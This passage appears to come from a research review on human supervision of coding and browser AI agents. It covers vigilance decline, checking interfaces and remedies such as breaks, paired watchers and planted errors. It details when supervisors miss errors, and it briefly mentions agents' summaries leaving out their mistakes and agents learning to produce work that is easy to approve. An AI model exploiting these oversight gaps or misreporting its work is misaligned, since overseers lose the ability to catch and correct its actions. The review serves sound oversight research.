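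There was some sign that developers chose where to direct their scrutiny. They were least likely to approve requests to read passwords and other sensitive files without careful checking (21 percent often did) and most likely to do so for access to the internet and connected tools (36 percent). Those who inspected the changed lines of code were also more careful about destructive commands. But the survey asked about habits at only one point in time, so it can't show whether anyone's scrutiny had become better or worse targeted.

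### Telling habituation from justified trust

Researchers need to know how often the agent's work is faulty as well as how closely people check it, because code can become safer even as scrutiny falls. Suppose that one pull request in ten contains a serious fault and reviewers catch 60 percent of these, so four faults get through in every hundred pull requests. A year later, reviewers catch only 40 percent. Three faults then get through if the agent has improved and only one pull request in twenty is faulty, but six get through if it hasn't improved.

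Researchers could plant errors to measure the share that reviewers catch, but this wouldn't by itself separate habituation from justified trust, because a reviewer who sensibly reads less will also miss more of them. To estimate how often the agent's changes contain faults that weren't planted, researchers could give a random sample of each month's pull requests, including rejected ones, to experts who don't know the agent, the month or the first reviewer's decision. The researchers would also need to record how long the original reviewers had each change open, and ideally what they looked at.

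Approval can't substitute for this second look. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026), an analysis of 1,210 agent-written bug fixes merged into Python projects, found that acceptance wasn't a reliable sign of quality. Later reverts are more informative. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares 26,283 pull requests over the 90 days after they were merged. Developers reverted those from OpenAI's Codex about half as often as human-written ones, and those from Devin about 1.3 times as often. On that evidence, a reviewer would have more reason to relax with Codex than with Devin. In *Habituation at the Gate*, approvals rose by 1.8 points for Codex and 3.8 for Devin, but with so few reviewers either increase could be due to chance.

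If trust is justified, people should also reduce checking most where mistakes matter least. Agarwal and colleagues found some evidence of this in projects that accepted agents' work without review. These projects skipped review for 69 percent of the agents' changes to tests, but for only 25 percent of their bug fixes. Habituation would be more likely to reduce checking wherever the requests look alike, including where an error would be serious.

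A sharper test would be for a company to switch to a less reliable agent whose requests look the same. Reviewers whose trust follows the evidence should start checking more once they find a few faults. Habituated reviewers would probably carry on as before, and might not notice that the agent had become worse, since they would have to read the code to find out.

Even a long, accurate record can mislead people about rare harm. If one session in 1,000 includes a dangerous action, about 47 percent of people will have seen none after 750 sessions. They may be right to trust the agent with ordinary code, but they can't tell from their experience whether it is safe to stop watching for dangerous actions.

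## What is known about watching browser agents and several agents at once?

In the few experiments so far, people who checked a browser agent's finished work missed about half of its wrong answers. No published study seems to have measured whether people watching a browser agent miss more errors the longer they watch. There is even less evidence about people who supervise several agents at once, and much of it comes from related tasks such as supervising drones.

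### What the supervisor sees

The supervisor of a browser agent may have up to four views of a run: the live page, stored screenshots, a written list of the agent's actions and a summary. Magentic-UI, a research system from Microsoft, offers all four. It shows the plan and the actions as text on one side of the screen, with a short summary after each group of actions. The other side shows the live browser or the stored screenshots.

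A command from a coding agent usually contains much of what the supervisor needs to judge it, such as the name of the folder to be deleted. A browser agent's action may be just a click on "Continue", and whether that is harmless or commits the user to a subscription depends on the page. A programmer can also compare the old and new versions of a file, but websites seldom list everything the agent changed. The screen shows only the pages the agent opened, so a supervisor who sees the agent choose a ticket may never learn that another site had a cheaper one.

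In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how watching an agent affects what people notice on a page. The tasks took place on websites with dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users, such as a consent box ticked in advance. Participants did some tasks themselves. For others, they supervised Operator, an early browser agent from OpenAI, by watching a recording of it. They could pause the recording, let it play to approve an action, or skip to object.

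Supervisors avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone for 10 of the 16 dark patterns, equally often for four and less often for two. (The paper's text gives 14 improvements, but its table shows 10.) For pre-ticked boxes, avoidance rose from 33 to 80 percent. But participants often stopped the agent simply because it did something unexpected, so they could avoid a trick without recognising it. Operator may also have avoided some tricks without help.

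Participants reported noticing fewer dark patterns when supervising. They tended to look only at the item or tab the agent had chosen, and one said of the other products, "I did not even see other ones." Eight people described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions, often missing actions because the screen changed so fast. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

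### How products ask people to watch or confirm

Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the help page for Chrome's browser agent, calls monitoring "the most important way to protect against risk". Users review a plan before the agent starts and can take over at any time. The agent is meant to ask before it sends a message, submits a form or changes the user's data, and it may leave the last step of a payment to the user. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explains that Chrome lists each step in a work log and asks for confirmation before opening certain sensitive sites, such as banks.

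Google lets Ultra plan subscribers request up to 200 of these tasks a day. Watching 200 five-minute tasks one after another would take nearly 17 hours, so heavy users trying to follow the advice to monitor have to choose which tasks to watch. Google recommends extra care with important tasks and with sites that hold financial, legal or medical information.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page for a product that the company no longer offers, describes a "watch mode" that required the user's supervision on certain sites. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*, which covers the company's own browser, describes a similar safeguard in which the agent pauses on some sensitive sites to make sure the user is watching.

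OpenAI's cloud browser can keep working after the user closes the computer. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or confirmation of a consequential action such as a booking. By default it also asks before visiting a new website, though users can let ChatGPT review each address and ask only about those that seem unsafe.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three settings for its browser agent. Users can approve each action, let an automated check block unsafe ones, or skip approvals altogether. The automated check is the default when the agent runs in the side panel of Cowork, Anthropic's app for delegating office work. Anthropic still advises people to supervise the agent closely when money, important files or messages sent in their name are involved, and it prohibits the agent from making purchases in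 any setting.

Users can still watch the agent browse in OpenAI's and Anthropic's desktop apps. The user and ChatGPT can see the same page, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* describes the agent clicking and typing "while you watch".

Requiring people to watch a browser agent keeps them present, but their attention can still wander. The agent also stops and waits for confirmation, as a coding agent does when it asks for permission, but only before actions that the software treats as consequential. If the agent picks the wrong date and asks for confirmation five pages later, on the payment page, the user has to notice the mistake there.

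### Three studies of Magentic-UI

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people find Magentic-UI's mistakes. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and approve consequential actions. People and agent together failed one of nine attempts to put a pizza in a shopping cart, five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetizers, and ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. These counts exclude attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

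The aquarium errors were easy to overlook. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none arrived at the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which affected the price. Only two people noticed this, one whom the agent had prompted and one who happened to be watching at the right moment.

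Participants found the record of the agent's steps long and repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back after missing something. Some noticed a problem but did nothing about it. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it.

The second study tested three shorter ways of presenting a finished run. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A "citation" version explained the answer in prose, with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed what a correct answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. Eight of the participants had also been in the first study. With each version, they judged two wrong answers and one correct one:

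| Version | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 8.7 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. This may be why the flowchart did worst, since it showed a sensible sequence of steps and hid the mistakes within them. But each version came with different tasks, so the errors in the specification's tasks may have been easier to spot. People also spent longer on the specification and went back to the full record more often.

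For the third study, the researchers recruited new participants and built a display that marked each requirement in the specification with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, with links to the relevant text and screenshots. Participants judged four answers with this display and four with the standard one, with about five minutes per answer. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

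Accuracy was 73 percent with the standard display and 77 percent with the new one. The paper's averages for each kind of response imply that the new display didn't help people catch any more errors:

| Measure | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
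| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The hit rate was 54 percent with either display, and the small gain in accuracy came from two fewer false alarms. People caught errors about 40 seconds faster with the new display, but the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. More worryingly, people were also more confident in their wrong answers with the new display, although with so few people that effect is uncertain too. The green ticks may have contributed to it. The researchers added them by hand, following the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly recorded it as met.

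These hit rates may be higher than they would be in ordinary use. Participants knew their job was to judge the answers, half or more of which were wrong, and in the third study many redid the task in their own browser. Several said they wouldn't put in that much effort in everyday life.

### Faster answers about a finished run

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer gain in speed. Its software shows each agent as a worker at a desk in a cartoon office, and the user can open a desk to see a feed of the agent's activity, a timeline, its files and its commands. Eight people answered 14 or 15 questions about each of two finished runs, one in AgentGUI and one in an existing dashboard. The questions included what the agent had produced and how long it had spent on each part of the job.

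Participants took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI, compared with 145 on the older dashboard, and their accuracy rose from 80 to 93 percent. They also found AgentGUI less demanding and less frustrating. Practice is unlikely to explain the difference, because the order of the two displays varied and nobody saw the same run twice. One unusually low score of 50 percent on the older dashboard accounts for part of the gain in accuracy.

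This tested how well participants could look things up, which is a different task from detecting a rare error during a watch. Each question told participants what to look for, and the quiz included guidance on where to find it. A supervisor watching a live run doesn't know whether anything is wrong, or when to look. Someone might quickly find a particular command when asked about it, but never think to check it after 40 minutes of harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues leave experiments with live human steering to future work.

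### Would detection fall over a long watch?

The study by Tang and colleagues comes closest to testing live supervision, because people watched the agent as it worked. However, it compared supervising with working alone and didn't track detection over time.

The vigilance literature predicts that someone who watches a browser agent continuously will become less vigilant, for the same reasons as someone who watches a live coding run. *Underload on the Road*, a study of partially automated driving, notes that vigilance is more likely to decline when a task is undemanding and its signals are rare, as they are with a browser agent that mostly behaves well. The prediction is uncertain because deciding whether a booking matches a request is a cognitive judgement, and laboratory results for such judgements are inconsistent.

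Many browser tasks may also end before vigilance declines much. Each new task brings different pages and a different goal, which might relieve the monotony, as other duties seem to have done for the Boeing 747 pilots. The prediction applies best to long, repetitive jobs, such as copying 300 invoices into an accounting system.

Recordings like those of Operator would make this fairly easy to test. Researchers could show people an hour of recorded runs with errors planted at known times, and reverse the order of the runs for half the participants. If both groups caught fewer errors in the second half-hour, the difficulty of the runs couldn't be the reason. Participants would have less at stake than with their own money, but they would all see the same errors.

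### Several agents at once

People often do something else while an agent works. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* scrolled through YouTube. Some start more agents. Four of the people Pu and colleagues interviewed ran several at once, and one described "skipping between conversations" to keep track of them.

Switching between agents could help a supervisor stay alert. While one agent waits for a page to load, another may have just finished something, so the supervisor has less idle time to daydream. On the mindlessness theory, this variety should slow the decline in detection. Under depletion theory, detection should instead decline faster, because someone supervising four agents has to judge roughly four times as many actions and remember four sets of instructions.

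Rann and Almor offer some evidence on doing two things at once. In the first of their two driving experiments, 56 students responded to letters on a screen, and then did the same while steering a cursor to follow a moving target. During the combined task, they kept responding to about 98 percent of the letters that required a response, but more slowly as time passed.

The rare event was the letter X, which made up about a fifth of the letters. Participants had to withhold a response when it appeared, and they did so only about 71 percent of the time. Their performance on it improved and then declined at two of the three speeds, and stayed level at the third. Everyone did the single task first, so the experiment can't show whether adding a second task lessened or worsened the decline. Both tasks also stayed in view, whereas someone who turns to a second browser agent may lose sight of the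 first.

Drone operators faced a similar problem with memory. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* describes research on how many unmanned aircraft one person can supervise. At the start of that project, operators had to check each aircraft's health repeatedly during the mission by comparing its readings by hand with the manufacturer's checklist. This relied heavily on prospective memory (remembering to do something later). The researchers identified these checks as the main point where operators' attention failed, and tried a display with orange and red fault warnings.

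A supervisor with four agents also has to remember to check each one. An agent that needs permission will remind them, but one that has misunderstood the task and is filling in the wrong form will not. If the supervisor responds mainly to requests, the agents that never ask get the least attention.

Software can make supervising agents feel more manageable. *ParallelPilot* (2026) describes a tool for supervising several coding agents and reports users' ratings, including how disruptive they found switching and how confident they felt about stepping in. These ratings don't measure how many errors people missed, and Magentic-UI's users became more confident without catching more errors.

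### Four agents checked in turn

Suppose a supervisor checks four browser agents in turn, spending one minute on each, so each agent goes unwatched for three minutes at a time. Suppose also that errors happen at random times and stay visible, and that the supervisor always recognises them when checking that agent.

A quarter of the errors happen while the supervisor is looking at that agent, so there is no delay. The other three quarters happen during the three-minute gap, and wait 1.5 minutes on average. The average delay is therefore:

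(1/4 × 0) + (3/4 × 1.5) = 1.125 minutes, or about 68 seconds

For *n* agents and checks lasting *s* minutes each, the average delay is (*n* − 1)²*s* / 2*n*. With eight agents and one-minute checks, it is just over three minutes.

Faster lookup would shorten the delay. If each check took as long as one question in the AgentGUI study, the average delay with four agents would be 163 seconds with the older dashboard and 101 seconds with AgentGUI. AgentGUI could therefore help someone supervising several agents even if it didn't improve their vigilance.

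An average delay of 68 seconds is harmless if the agent is drafting a table, but not if it is about to send a customer's details to the wrong company. If errors do their damage immediately, the supervisor can stop at most the quarter that happen while they are watching. If the supervisor has 30 seconds to stop each error, the maximum rises to 37.5 percent, because they can also stop errors that happen in the last 30 seconds before they start watching again.

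Real supervisors don't keep such a regular schedule. If the gaps between checks on one agent alternated between one minute and five, they would still average three minutes, but the average delay would rise from 68 to 98 seconds, because more errors would fall in the long gaps.

People also miss errors they look at. Suppose the supervisor has an 85 percent chance of recognising an error at each check and can't catch a missed one until the next round. The average delay is then about 1.8 minutes. If a vigilance decrement reduced that chance to 70 percent, the delay would rise to about 2.8 minutes. These figures assume that missing an error once doesn't make the supervisor more likely to miss it again. But someone who accepted a wrong date the first time may well accept it again, in which case checking more often wouldn't help.

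## Do breaks, rotation, rewards and training keep supervisors alert?

Rest is the best-supported remedy for the vigilance decrement, and it should help people who supervise agents as long as the agent also pauses during the break. The evidence for feedback, rewards and training is weaker or mixed. No published study seems to have tested any of these remedies on people supervising a long agent run, so the case for each depends on how closely the original experiments resemble that work.

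### Rest and shorter watches

In 1943, Mackworth and Kenneth Craik wrote an unpublished report for RAF Coastal Command on the best length for an airborne radar watch. In Mackworth's later clock test, a half-hour break between half-hour watches fully restored detection. But that schedule would leave each watcher idle for half of a shift.

Shorter breaks work too. *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables* (Bergum and Lehr, 1963) describes 14 experiments with about 600 National Guard trainees in Texas. The trainees sat in soundproof booths, facing a circle of 20 red lamps that lit up one after another, four every second. They had to press a button when a lamp failed to light.

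In two of these experiments, half of the trainees watched for 90 minutes without stopping, while the others spent ten minutes outside the booth after each of the first two half-hours. Detection stayed almost constant in the trainees who rested and fell markedly in those who didn't. The benefit of each break lasted through the next half-hour. This was true with 24 signals an hour and with only six, or one lamp in 2,400. Bergum and Lehr measured detections and response times but not false alarms, so rest may have made people more willing to respond rather than better at telling signals from harmless events.

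Rests of under two minutes have also helped, though in much faster tasks. Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, had students watch for small ovals that appeared slightly too far from the centre of the screen, at 50 ovals a minute. After a few minutes, each student either rested for 1.76 minutes, carried on, or did something else for the same time. In the second experiment, with 521 students, performance changed as follows (A′ is a measure of sensitivity on which 1 is perfect):

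| Activity during the 1.76 minutes | Change in A′ | Change in response time |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | +0.053 | 12 ms faster |
| Remembering letters | +0.024 | 4 ms slower |
| Watching for a rare letter | +0.004 | 25 ms slower |
| Remembering the positions of dots | −0.011 | 18 ms slower |
| Carrying on with the ovals | −0.043 | 41 ms slower |

Only the gain from rest and the loss from continuing the task were statistically significant for A′. A′ can also change when the response criterion shifts, so the experiment doesn't show what rest restored. Helton and Russell tested people for less than two minutes after the break, so the benefit may have faded soon afterwards.

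These results bear on a dispute about whether people need rest. Ariga and Lleras argued in 2011 that brief, rare diversions can prevent the decrement, because people let go of the task's goal and then take it up again. Helton and Russell challenged this in their 2012 paper "Brief mental breaks and content-free cues may not keep you focused". In the first experiment of their 2015 work, with 266 students, sensitivity fell about as much after a switch to the letter-watching task as it did without any interruption. In the second, the switch seemed to hold off the decline. A diversion may therefore slow the decline, but rest is the safer choice. For a supervisor, switching between agents is probably more like switching to the letter-watching task than like resting.

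A break may not help if people don't know when it will end. Helton and Russell point to an earlier study in which people waited without knowing when the task would resume, which made the break a kind of watch. Their own participants saw a countdown. Someone who leaves the desk but keeps listening for an agent's notification may get little rest, so the supervisor should turn notifications off and know when the run will resume. What people look at during a break may matter less. McGarry and colleagues showed people pictures of nature or cities for almost six minutes after a half-hour watch, and the choice of pictures made no significant difference.

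Shorter watches help because much of the decline comes early. Suppose a supervisor's detection rate falls from 85 to 80 percent in the first 15 minutes of a watch, reaches 75 percent at half an hour and stays there. A supervisor who watches for two hours without a break misses about 24 percent of signals. If breaks restore detection completely, half-hour watches reduce this to 20 percent and 15-minute watches to 17.5 percent.

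Rest can only bring people back to their starting level. That would be little help to supervisors like Anthropic's testers, most of whom approved the dangerous command even early in a session.

### The agent has to stop as well

Trainees in Bergum and Lehr's study couldn't miss signals during breaks because there were none until they returned to their booths, but an agent that keeps working during its supervisor's break can delete files while nobody is watching.

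Suppose the supervisor in the example takes a ten-minute break after every 30 minutes of watching and returns fully recovered. They catch 80 percent of harmful actions while watching, but they watch only three quarters of the run. If the agent works at the same pace throughout and its harmful actions can't be undone, the supervisor catches 60 percent overall, compared with about 76 percent without breaks. A break after each half-hour would raise the overall catch rate only if it lasted less than about 90 seconds.

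Pausing the agent during breaks removes this problem, and the only drawback is a longer run. The ten-minute breaks in Bergum and Lehr's experiments added 20 minutes to a 90-minute watch. During a break, the agent could keep searching files or drafting text that nobody will use yet, as long as it can't take actions that are hard to reverse.

Permission prompts make pausing easier because the agent already waits for an answer. If each agent stops at its first unanswered prompt, a supervisor with four agents returns from a break to at most four requests. With auto-approve on, somebody has to pause the run deliberately, which may be unpopular in a company where agents already spend most of their time waiting for people.

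### A second person

Instead of pausing the agent, a team could have another person take over. Bergum and Lehr tested a similar arrangement in their final experiment, where pairs of trainees monitored the lamps for 150 minutes and staggered their ten-minute breaks so that one of them was always on watch. Detection declined only slightly. But every group in that experiment had some combination of breaks, a partner and visits from a sergeant, so no group kept an ordinary watch for comparison.

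Having two people watch at once also helped. In an experiment with 42 trainees, pairs who could discuss the signals kept a high combined detection rate for 90 minutes, while people working alone detected significantly fewer signals from the second half-hour onwards. In pairs who couldn't discuss the signals, each person's detection still declined.

Pairs do better partly because one person can catch what the other misses. If each catches 70 percent of signals and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 91 percent. Two people who each refuse only 5 percent of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did late in a session, would together refuse just under 10 percent. The gain is smaller if both tend to miss the same commands, which seems likely if they have the same gaps in knowledge.

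Someone can take over the lamps knowing only one rule, but a new agent supervisor has to learn what the user asked for, what the agent has already changed, and which proposals the previous supervisor refused and why. Reading the whole log could take up most of a short watch.

A short handover note would save time, but an agent's own summary may leave out its mistakes. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) covers how to identify the decisions in a coding agent's run that a user ought to verify. Its test material includes requirements that an agent left out and changes to what the code does. A list of such decisions, with the evidence for each, could be a good starting point for a relief supervisor, although the method wasn't designed for handovers.

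A relief supervisor hasn't just approved a hundred harmless prompts, so they may look at the next one more carefully. But they might also assume that their colleague has already checked everything important. To test this, researchers could plant errors before and after a handover and compare how many the relief supervisor catches with how many a supervisor who stayed on catches. They should count errors in the first few minutes after the handover separately, because the newcomer knows least then.

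### Telling people how they are doing

Mackworth found that feedback could reduce or remove the decline, and more recent experiments with periodic scores have found a benefit in some groups. Bergum and Lehr had less success. They had three groups of 20 trainees keep watch for an hour. A green light marked hits and a red light marked misses, for every signal in one group, half of the signals in another and none in the third. Groups that got more feedback detected more signals, but the differences weren't statistically significant and detection declined overall. The feedback also didn't improve detection in a later 90-minute watch without feedback. With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

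Bergum and Lehr could switch on the red light because they knew when every signal had occurred. Most supervisors have nobody who can tell them straight away that they have approved a harmful action. A deleted folder may be noticed within minutes, but a subtle fault in a payment system could take months to find, and some mistakes will never be found. Feedback about harmless actions is easier to provide, but a green light after every harmless approval would remind the supervisor how rare danger is. In searches for rare targets, that kind of feedback can make people miss more of them. Feedback should therefore concentrate on dangerous actions that supervisors approved, using planted errors so that the right answer is known in advance.

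### Money and a known finishing time

In Bergum and Lehr's experiment, paying people to detect signals improved their performance for only the first 20 minutes of an hour-long watch. Bergum and Lehr promised 20 trainees 20 cents for every signal they detected and deducted 20 cents for every miss. The most anyone could earn was $2.40. After the first 20 minutes, these trainees detected no more signals than an unpaid group. In a later 90-minute watch without pay, they started level with the unpaid group and did worse in the last hour.

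The payment may have lost its effect because there was less money left to win as the hour went on, as in the small-loss version of the experiment by Esterman and colleagues. This suggests giving supervisors one substantial reward or responsibility that depends on the whole run, rather than a small bonus for each problem they catch.

Rewards also have to account for false alarms. Bergum and Lehr neither rewarded nor penalised them, so trainees could only earn more by pressing the button when in doubt. A supervisor paid for each dangerous command they refused would have a similar reason to refuse almost everything. Deducting money for refusing harmless commands would discourage this, but too large a deduction would make supervisors reluctant to refuse any command.

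Telling people when a monitoring session will end is easy and may help them recover late in the session. Bergum and Lehr told 20 trainees that their session would last 135 minutes and let them keep a watch or clock. Their detections rose by 18 percent between the fourth of five periods and the last, while those of trainees who didn't know the length stayed flat. The two groups didn't differ significantly over the whole session, so this was a late recovery and not a general improvement. Supervisors can know when their own session will end even when they don't know when the agent will finish. This would be most useful if the agent left its riskiest actions, such as releasing the code, until near the end of the session.

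### Having to answer for what was missed

People also detect more when somebody may check on them. Bergum and Lehr told 20 trainees that a lieutenant colonel or a master sergeant would occasionally visit their booths. Each trainee had about four visits in 135 minutes, and the visitor pointed out any signal the trainee missed. The visited group did better throughout than 20 trainees who had no visits. Performance declined in both groups at first, but only the unvisited group declined again in the third period. The visitor's rank made no significant difference.

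The visits provided feedback, broke the monotony and reminded people that somebody cared about the result. They also depended on knowing when the signals would occur, since the visitor arrived between signals and stayed until at least one had appeared. A manager who visited someone supervising an agent would rarely see a dangerous command unless somebody had planted one.

*When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) studied accountability for checking AI output in six experiments with 1,370 people. In the first, participants imagined working for a marketing agency and reviewed four AI-written social media posts for a clothing shop. Two posts contained false claims, one about opening hours and one about free shipping. The researchers told some participants to check everything thoroughly, submit the posts to a manager and justify their decisions. They told the others that a basic check was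 enough and that no manager would review the posts.

People who felt less accountable scored higher on a complacency scale, and higher scorers were more likely to accept the false posts. Each extra point on the scale was associated with about 75 percent higher odds of accepting the post with the wrong opening hours and 60 percent higher odds of accepting the one with the wrong shipping offer. Complacency was not significantly linked to accepting the two accurate posts. An experiment in which 160 retail workers checked a summary of customer reviews found a similar pattern.

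This evidence for accountability is weaker than it may appear, because Le and Kunz based their main analyses on how accountable people felt, not on the instructions they were randomly assigned. People who are careful by nature may both feel more accountable and check more closely. After accounting for complacency, feeling accountable had no significant direct link with accepting either false post. The experiments also used single, short tasks, so they can't show whether accountability slows a decline in vigilance over hours.

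The later experiments suggest when accountability might matter most. One involved a refund report that failed to mention a missing charger. Feeling less accountable was clearly associated with complacency only when people had both a complicated procedure and several other urgent jobs, as many people supervising agents do. In another experiment, the AI had left a doctor's break out of a clinic's schedule. Complacent people were less willing to check the AI's work if their job was closely tied to a team's, but not if they worked independently. A company that puts several people in charge of one run should therefore make clear who is accountable for each decision.

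Le and Kunz also compared judging people by the outcome of a warranty claim with judging them by whether they followed procedure. More complacent people reported a stronger tendency to go along with an AI's mistakes when the company judged procedure, but not when it judged outcomes. Judging outcomes suits mistakes that are frequent and soon discovered. If an agent causes serious harm only once in a thousand sessions, most supervisors who approve everything will still have a clean record. Reviewing a sample of their decisions would better show how carefully they work.

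The way a company describes its agents may also affect how responsible people feel. Fortune (2026) reports an experiment by the consulting firm BCG with more than 1,200 human resources and finance professionals. All of them checked the same document for errors, but BCG told some that it came from a human employee, others that it came from an AI tool, and the rest that it came from a named AI "employee". People who thought it came from the AI employee found fewer errors and felt less accountable for mistakes. They were also more likely to ask a colleague to review it. Calling an agent a tool is an easy precaution, though the experiment doesn't show that it would keep anyone alert for longer.

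### Training and stimulants

Training can improve a supervisor's ability to recognise a dangerous action without making their attention last longer. Skilled programmers were better at detecting faults overall in *Looks Fine to Me*, which is a good reason to teach supervisors the work they supervise, but the result does not show how detection changes during a watch.

Bergum and Lehr tested whether practice with frequent signals would help people detect rare ones. Eighty trainees watched for 45 minutes at one signal rate, rested for 50 minutes and then watched at another. Practice at either rate had no significant effect on detection at the other. The display made a larger difference. Trainees detected 94.9 percent of signals when a needle swung away from the centre of a meter, compared with 82.2 percent when a lamp failed to light.

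People had little to learn in the lamp task, so training could do more for supervisors who have to judge commands or code. Practice with realistic failures seems more promising than general warnings to be careful. Supervisors would learn what dangerous actions look like and see that an agent which usually works can still fail. To find out whether such practice also reduces the vigilance decrement, researchers would have to compare trained and untrained supervisors both early and late in a watch.

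Mackworth found that amphetamines could improve vigilance in the short term. Bergum and Lehr's earlier literature survey listed Benzedrine, an amphetamine, among the few things with a consistent effect, but they left it out of their own experiments. Few employers could responsibly give amphetamines to supervisors. Caffeine is more realistic and may help a supervisor who is sleepy. It is less likely to help one who is well rested but habitually approves prompts without reading them. Neither drug would help a supervisor recognise a dangerous command that they don't understand.

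### Proposals for people supervising agents

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi propose many of these remedies for agent supervisors in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that supervising agents wears down the abilities that people need to do it well. The paper is a review and a set of proposals, and doesn't test any of them. These are the ones that concern people and their schedules:

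- **Time on watch:** Companies would enforce breaks, move people between tasks and divide long or high-stakes runs among several people. Rotation could include doing the same work with and without AI.
- **Training:** Supervisors would regularly do the underlying work without AI, practise judging AI output and learn to notice when their own attention is slipping.
- **Roles and rewards:** Supervisors would have relevant expertise and no personal interest in approving the agent's work. Companies would drop output targets that discourage careful checking, and reward good oversight instead.

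Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also suggest that supervisors who miss a planted error get a break, a different task or more training. They note that some remedies, including breaks and rotation, don't depend on the supervisor's judgement at the time. This is an advantage because people often can't tell when they are performing badly.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The reply is that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions while a longer plan is under way. The evidence cited against the objection is users' own accounts of losing focus and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with AI. Neither shows that supervisors detect fewer dangerous actions, so adaptation remains possible. But supervisors who adapt by learning that most prompts are harmless may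 become worse at catching the harmful ones.

A second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi partly agree, but reply that explanations can be wrong, can encourage misplaced trust and can't cure the fatigue of a long session. In trials of Magentic-UI, a clearer display didn't help people catch more errors, which lends their reply some support.

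According to the paper, safety rules already require human oversight, and nobody has yet demonstrated that well-aligned AI will make it unnecessary, though others may argue that it will. If developers train agents on people's approvals, tired supervisors could teach the agents to produce work that is easy to approve but not necessarily correct.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi acknowledge that people may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. They also warn that employers could use records of supervisors' attention for surveillance or performance reviews. A supervisor who expects a penalty for a slow or inconsistent answer may focus on looking attentive.

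### Which remedies should come first

The order of the remedies below reflects both how strong the evidence is that each one helps people keep detecting signals and how easily a team could use it for agents. Experiments with people supervising agents could easily change this order.

| Rank | Remedy | Evidence from long watches | Transfer to agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short watches with real breaks | Strong, from several experiments | Easy if the agent pauses |
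| 2 | A second person watching at the same time | Moderate, and partly a matter of arithmetic | Fairly easy but expensive |
| 3 | Spot checks and clear personal responsibility | Moderate for visits, weak for accountability alone | Fairly easy if the checker knows the right answers |
| 4 | Feedback on misses | Mixed | Hard without planted errors |
| 5 | Handing over to a rested person | Indirect | Hard, because the newcomer has to learn the context |
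| 6 | Rewards | Mixed, and sometimes brief | Hard to design without encouraging needless refusals or approvals |
| 7 | Training | Little evidence that it slows the decline | Fairly easy, and worthwhile for recognising faults |
| 8 | Stimulants | Short-term benefit from amphetamines | Amphetamines are unsuitable, and caffeine is mainly useful against sleepiness |

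## Can the supervisor's task be redesigned so that detection holds up?

Changing the supervisor's task can raise detection, but nobody has yet shown that it keeps detection steady through a long agent run. Most of the evidence comes from inspection tasks, airports and flight simulators, where researchers made signals more frequent or gave people more to do. Agent software allows a more drastic change, in which an automated check makes most of the decisions and the person makes only a few.

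### Planted errors

People miss rare signals partly because they are rare, so one remedy is to add artificial ones. In 1964 the psychologist Robert Wilkinson tested artificial signals as an aid to inspection work, and later laboratory experiments support the idea. Students who monitored a display for two hours detected more real signals when experimenters mixed in artificial ones that looked the same. Experimenters have also reduced the decline in detection over a session by making artificial signals more frequent as the session went on. For agent supervision, that suggests planting more artificial errors in the later hours of a run.

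Airports use planted errors on the largest scale, by projecting fake weapons onto X-rays of real bags. The software immediately tells screeners whether they caught or missed one. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, European rules limit each session at the screen to 20 minutes, so the fake weapons supplement short watches rather than replace them. It is hard to tell whether the fake weapons help screeners find real ones, because real weapons are rare and a missed one usually leaves no record.

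The formula for the best response criterion shows why planting errors could work. Suppose one agent action in 1,000 is dangerous and a supervisor treats misses and false alarms as equally bad. The supervisor should then refuse an action only if the evidence is at least 999 times as likely to come from a dangerous action as from a harmless one. Adding 19 planted errors to those 1,000 actions raises the prevalence to about 2 percent and lowers the required ratio to 49. For a supervisor with a d′ of 2.68, as in the earlier example, the hit rate at the best criterion rises from 11 to 46 percent, but false alarms also rise, from fewer than one to about 26 per 10,000 harmless actions.

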